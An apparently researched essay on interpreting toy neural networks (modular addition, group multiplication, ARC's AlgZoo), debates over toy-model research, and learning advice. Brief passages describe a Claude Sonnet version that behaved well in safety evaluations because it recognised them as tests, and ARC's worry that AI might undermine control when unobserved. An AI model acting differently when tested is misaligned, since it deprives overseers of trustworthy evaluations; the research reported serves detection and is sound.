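The extra factor makes the score depend on the difference between the inputs. With p = 5 and k = 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both equal 2, and the Clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time. The Pizza gives it 0.809 for 3 + 4 but only 0.309 for 0 + 2. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre, so it has no direction. The network must then rely on another frequency, at which they are closer together.

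The learner can test this by taking the logit of the correct answer for every pair and grouping the pairs by a − b. In a Pizza network, the logits within each group should be similar, while in a Clock network the grouping should make little difference. Zhong and colleagues' measure, *distance irrelevance*, is the average spread within the groups divided by the overall spread. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. In a Pizza network, small changes to the embeddings of a and b should also affect a logit in the same way. Zhong and colleagues measured the similarity of these effects as well, and it was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second.

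They then kept only one circle in the embedding of the constant-attention network. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A learner who had tried only the Clock might well have attributed the remaining 25% to noise. Plotting the errors against a − b would have shown that they were systematic.

Even circular embeddings are not universal. Zhong and colleagues varied the width of their one-layer transformers and how freely attention could depend on the input. Of the models that solved the task, only 34% met the researchers' criterion for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The researchers left these arrangements for later work.

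### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs to the ReLU. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs should have traced a circle that depended only on a + b. Instead they filled a disc, as expected from the Pizza, even in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. Across hundreds of trained networks, the neurons in both designs responded most strongly when a and b were close together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

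The differences Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' outputs are still real, but they now look more like differences of degree within one method. The newer result also suggests that the crucial multiplication happens in the MLP rather than attention. It is less of a problem for the original Fourier evidence, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs after the ReLU, where products of a-terms and b-terms would appear under either account.

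McCracken and colleagues offer a broader description that covers both methods, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, remainders for smaller moduli can determine a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use as moduli, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a fuzzy set of candidates that are close together on its circle. The network outputs the candidate that belongs to all of these sets.

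In experiments with many moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as this account predicts. But the agreement comes partly from describing the networks in less detail. Predicting which pairs a particular network will do worse on still requires knowing how strongly its scores depend on a − b.

### The same networks, two explanations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an operation for combining its elements that satisfies a few rules. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. The result depends on which comes first, so the network has to treat its two inputs differently.

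*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the Fourier algorithm to such groups. In this account, the network turns each element a into a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. It multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b), then scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), so the earlier algorithm is a special case. In the paper's main network, which combines reorderings of five objects, two such sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

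In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. Apart from a simple case involving only plus and minus signs, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. Instead, most neurons took only a few distinct values, one for each block of related reorderings, called a coset. For example, one kind of neuron is active when a particular object is certainly not in a particular position. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify the combined reordering.

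Interventions by Stander and colleagues seemed to support this account, which requires the contributions from the two inputs to cancel for certain pairs. Flipping the sign of both contributions left accuracy at 100%, while flipping only one reduced it to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which should make each neuron a better detector, lowered the loss. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well.

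Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure missing from both accounts. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, and each neuron works with a pair of these vectors. The neuron uses a matrix representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It also gives the same value to every reordering that sends its vector to the same place, which explains the cosets.

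The new account also explained a puzzling earlier result from Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the more common set and at least 100 for the other.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the coset interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method. The results went in the same direction. Stander and colleagues' experiments were therefore weak evidence for their account, because an intervention favours one explanation only if the rival explanation predicts a different result.

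As a stricter test, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights, without trying every input. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing above 0%. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For roughly half of the networks, it too guaranteed nothing above 0%, and many of these turned out to lack part of the proposed structure. Yet all the networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had observed. Wu and colleagues point out that a poor guarantee is weaker evidence against an explanation than a good guarantee is for it, because the calculation may have been too pessimistic.

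Theory now explains part of what these teams found. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how single-frequency neurons emerge in training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to every finite group. It proves that, from almost any random start, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, one of the basic sets of matrices from which all the group's other representations can be built. For modular addition, each irreducible representation corresponds to a single frequency.

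They also proved that each neuron ends up using its matrices in a simple, "rank-one" way, which matches the form Wu and colleagues found in trained weights. But the proof is for an idealised network that trains on every possible pair and whose neurons square their inputs. It does not explain the delay in grokking, or why about half of Wu and colleagues' ReLU networks did not fit their account.

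## Deciding when a model is understood and what the practice is worth

Wu and colleagues scored an explanation by the accuracy it could guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, instead asks for a best estimate, which can be too high or too low.

### Two standards for an explanation

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers, each with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. For ARC, explaining a model means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, deduced from its structure without sampling its outputs. A very crude estimate for a model choosing among ten answers would be 10% accuracy.

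ARC's more practical standard compares a mechanistic estimate of a model's accuracy with random sampling. If a model is right 95.3% of the time, testing it on 10,000 random inputs will typically give a figure within about 0.2 percentage points of its true accuracy. A mechanistic estimate using the same amount of computation should come at least as close on average. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions of the model.

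Working out a number from a model's structure, instead of measuring it by running the model, is useful because sampling is impractical for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that requires three independent conditions to hold. If each holds about one time in a million, estimating the probability directly takes roughly 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples. In the long run, ARC wants to find out whether a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testing many inputs may not reveal this, because the system might recognize the tests and behave differently.

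The stricter standard, surprise accounting, counts improbable facts in bits. A check that could equally have gone either way adds one bit, and a match with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. The total includes every such check in the explanation, plus any surprise about the model's accuracy that the explanation leaves. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. An explanation with a higher total relies on more coincidences than training could have produced, so it has probably missed a reason why some of them occur together.

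### Ten parameters, then thirty-two

ARC has spent the most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, so they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step:

new hidden values = ReLU(W_hh · old hidden values + W_hi · next number)

logits = W_oh · final hidden values

The smallest model has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, a and b. It has 4 weights in W_hh, 2 in W_hi and 4 in W_oh. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one.

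ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. Its two neurons finish with ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). When a = 3 and b = 1, these are 0 and 2. The output weights turn them into logits of −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, so the model picks the second number, 1.

The trained model is slightly less exact. The difference between its two logits is p·a − q·b, where p and q are positive and depend on which of six wedges the point (a, b) falls in. In four of the wedges p and q are unequal, but in the direction that keeps the answer right. The other two wedges contain the line a = b, where p and q should be equal but match only to about 1 part in 2,048. The model's dividing line is therefore slightly off, and the model makes mistakes only in the thin slivers between that line and the true one. With normally distributed inputs every direction in the plane is equally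 likely, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and ARC computed it in a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each weight in W_hh is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of p and q is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
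| That p and q match to 1 part in 2,048, in two wedges | 22 |

After that, the estimate is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, which probably had to push p and q together. ARC judged this match rather than measuring it, so the standard is less precise than the arithmetic makes it look.

The next model has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Even for a model this small, a region-by-region check would be too clumsy for ARC to accept as an explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat many regions together. Their estimates were about as efficient as sampling. They believe they "more-or-less" understand the model fully, though they are less sure than with the first one. They also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

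### Stuck at 432 parameters

The third model has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and listing them would take far more bits than the weights contain, so ARC looked for meaningful neurons instead.

Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated pair. Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, ignoring the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. If the sequence starts 1, 3, 2, the pair holds (0, 1), then (1, 2), then (3, 0). Neuron 7 uses them to compute the maximum so far minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, but each leaves out one earlier number. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. For example, leaving the 3 out of 1, 3 and 2 gives a maximum of 2.

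ARC extended the idea into a hand-built model that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons and the trained model has only 16, so the trained model must do at least part of the job differently. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC could not explain have dense connections to the others. ARC's approximations are also less accurate for more complicated neurons. ARC calls its explanation incomplete because it doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the model's accuracy, and has set this as an open challenge.

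Several readers of *AlgZoo* posted attempts in the comments. One found a simple formula that fit the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The formula used the largest and second-largest numbers so far, weighted by how long ago the largest had appeared. But the reader called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. It left out most of the other neurons, only partly explained how the weights produce the pattern, and didn't explain how the model tracks the second-largest number's position.

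Another attempt began by setting every input except the two largest to zero. Accuracy rose to 100%, so the model's mistakes evidently come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, which suggests that there is no small circuit to isolate. Later comments describe a hidden state that moves along a spiral, with the output weights converting its angle into a position. Someone replied asking for a mechanistic estimate based on this, and pointed out that the correlations would have to be deduced from the weights instead of observed. The reader then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step, which reduces the network to a linear calculation in each case. The reader was unsure whether this was what ARC wanted.

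No solution seems to have been published. ARC would regard a solution as a major research breakthrough. It has also opened a contest on an easier starting point, networks with random weights. ARC hopes to find good estimation methods for these networks and then adapt them to each step of training. Its current methods beat sampling on wide random networks but break down as the networks get deeper.

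Few learners will meet either of ARC's standards on anything but the smallest model, and they don't need to, but a rough version of the first is still useful. Before measuring how often a model fails on some group of inputs, the learner can try to predict the rate from the proposed mechanism. The bracket circuit, for example, should imply how quickly errors increase as a string comes closer to balancing. Comparing the prediction with the measured rate shows how much the explanation still misses, even when R² is 0.992. The 10-parameter model is also a good exercise because a learner can do the whole analysis with pen and paper.

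### Are toy models still worth researching?

In September 2025, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, advised newcomers against research on toy algorithmic models, listing it among the field's past fads and giving the grokking work as an example. Researchers already know that such models are sometimes interpretable, and Nanda doubts whether more detailed findings will carry over to real models because the toy ones are so artificial.

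This reflects a broader loss of confidence in complete reverse-engineering. Nanda reads the evidence as showing that models have some understandable high-level structure, which drives their important behaviour, and a very long tail of minor heuristics. Researchers can ignore the tail for most practical purposes, but not if they want guarantees or want to claim that they understand most of a model. Othello-GPT, with its hundreds of local rules, fits this picture well.

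Nanda now favours work that tests interpretability on real problems. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that appeared perfectly aligned in safety evaluations because it had detected that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting that difference seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test, so they could evaluate it again. A similar technique edits a disc in Othello-GPT by adding a vector. That toy exercise does not teach how to notice that evaluation results are suspiciously good.

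Nanda's objection does not apply to work done for practice. The warning about fads comes after the advice on first projects, which are meant to last one to five days and be thrown away. Nanda suggests thinking about novelty only when moving on to longer projects.

ARC takes nearly the opposite view, that the ambitious side of the field has put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so a method that fully explains a language model ought to be able to explain a network with a few hundred parameters. ARC argues that explaining such small networks should become fairly easy before anyone can expect to succeed with billions of parameters.

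The argument is sound if the goal is full understanding, but Nanda has given up that goal. Researchers may be able to detect deception in a particular model without explaining every weight. The long tail is harder to dismiss when estimating the chance of a one-in-a-billion failure, because the failure may come from there. ARC's difficulties with 432 parameters support both sides, because they show how much basic work remains and make complete reverse-engineering of large models look less likely. ARC wants algorithms to produce the estimates and does not expect people to do the reverse-engineering by hand. It says "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

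An earlier dispute was about whether researchers were choosing tasks that suited their methods. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, offered two trained networks as challenges and kept the rules behind their labels secret. Casper argued in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the field's progress had come largely from cherry-picked models and tasks. The challenges were meant to prevent such cherry-picking.

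Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both. The first network gave images of handwritten digits one label if they were very close to or very far from a target image, and the other label if they were in between. Casper had shown contestants the target image as a hint. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had learned detectors for the target and its opposite, and they confirmed this account with causal scrubbing, the swapping test that Redwood Research had used on brackets.

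The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. The rule defining the classes was an arbitrary mixture of square roots, powers and thresholds. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* explains how the network assigns its labels but argues that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from the network, because the network had not learned it. Nearly all the computation happened in the embeddings, and the network seemed to label a pair by interpolating from nearby pairs. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk", noting that it did not explain why the network's errors clustered near the curved boundaries between classes.

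This result helps correct the impression left by modular addition, where the network does contain a neat algorithm. Casper feared that such examples encourage people to think that neural networks find programs, when many may only be interpolating. A learner who gets stuck may therefore be looking for a compact algorithm that doesn't exist. One way to check is to see whether the model's errors concentrate where training examples are sparse or the correct answer changes abruptly.

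Casper called these two challenges "completely toy" and wrote that future challenges and benchmarks should not be. A commenter took this as a call to drop toy problems altogether, but acknowledged that this might be a misreading. The commenter objected that toy problems are accessible, quick to repeat and good for isolating one difficulty at a time. New methods often perform badly at first, the commenter argued, and a standard set of small problems can show which of them deserve more work. Researchers can then discard the ones that fail to scale. Casper replied that toy problems, cherry-picking and a lack of scalability had helped make the field relatively unproductive.

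The commenter's argument is stronger when it comes to testing methods. InterpBench, for instance, could distinguish between two circuit-finding methods only because its circuits were known. But success on a toy model is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere, and Casper is right that researchers can keep collecting such successes for years. Casper's own challenges were informative despite being toys, largely because the solvers had not chosen the tasks. Learners can get some of the same benefit by working on a model someone else picked.

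### From exercises to research

Nanda recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on small practice projects, before moving to sprints of one or two weeks. Nanda singles out the ARENA sections on building a transformer, the basic interpretability tools, causal interventions and sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into more interpretable features), but none of the four toy-model sets.

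The suggested starter projects all use language models. A learner might replicate the finding that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses a request, then look for a similar direction for another concept. They might also train probes for true and false statements on a newer model and look for cases where the probes fail. More exploratory options include studying models trained to hide a secret word, or models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow harmful task. Someone who has worked through Othello-GPT will already know how to train the probes and apply the interventions, but will no longer have an exact rule to check the answers against.

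In August 2025, Nanda advertised a stream at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. Applicants spent about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, and could take up to two more hours to write a summary. Nanda looked for a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and clear writing, but most of all he wanted to learn something new. About 32 applicants would go on to a five-week online phase, and about eight of those to twelve weeks of research in person.

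The rules allowed a toy model, but a standard analysis of one would probably have been a poor choice because Nanda was more excited about problems closer to current interests. Long preparation was not essential, since five of Nanda's eight scholars in an earlier cohort had started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. In its description of the Winter 2027 stream, *Neel Nanda*, MATS again emphasises practical problems such as detecting deception and understanding why a model did something concerning.

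It is unclear how many people still choose toy models for their projects. ARENA ends with a week of capstone projects, but its two 2026 impact reports don't list the topics. There seems to be no public count for MATS either.

The evidence on learning is also thin. ARENA surveyed the 29 participants in its January and February 2026 programme before and after the course. Their average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7 out of 10. For the 26 participants in May and June, ARENA reports that confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9, and confidence in building a one-layer transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2.

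These are large gains, but participants rated themselves, and there was no comparison group. The interpretability week also covered language-model circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders, and the toy-model sets are electives. Neither report isolates the effect of the toy exercises or tests whether participants did better research afterwards. A fairer test would randomly assign learners to a toy model or a small language-model project, have them all investigate an unfamiliar model, and have graders who don't know the assignments assess the results. Without such a test, the case for toy exercises rests mainly on how closely their techniques resemble those used in research, which justifies doing one or two of them but not spending months on them.

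### Working with AI

Nanda advises learners to use language models heavily for tutoring, finding papers and getting criticism. For coding exercises such as ARENA's, Nanda recommends keeping the model in a separate browser window and not copying its code, because the aim is to learn rather than to finish. ARENA's own more recent advice is less strict. For research, Nanda considers AI coding tools essential, and also encourages MATS applicants to use them. If an AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment, Nanda suggests rewriting it by hand before publishing, in case it has hidden bugs.

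Language models tend to give overly positive feedback on a user's work. Nanda recommends presenting the work as someone else's and asking for harsh criticism. A learner could do this with an explanation of a toy model, ask the language model for other mechanisms that would produce the same results, and then run an experiment to distinguish between them.

According to Nanda, simple AI agents could already solve some auditing games by September 2025. In these games, the player has to discover a property that researchers have hidden in a model. Nobody seems to have published how often the agents of 2026 solve toy-model exercises on their own. The famous exercises would be a poor test because detailed solutions to modular addition and the bracket classifier are easy to find online, so an agent could describe the rotation method without examining the network. A model newly trained on an unfamiliar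 task would be a better test.

ARC's contest on random networks is partly an experiment with this kind of automation. Contestants may use language models as much as they like and don't have to understand the code. ARC says the models are rapidly getting better at such problems, but it is unsure whether it will learn anything general from entries written mostly by AI. It also warns that the program that counts a submission's computation is easy to cheat.

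Someone who gives the 432-parameter model to an agent will also have to decide whether to trust the result. ARC provides five more models with the same architecture, trained from different random starts. If the agent has found a real method, that method should also give good estimates of these models' accuracies before the agent sees the measured values.
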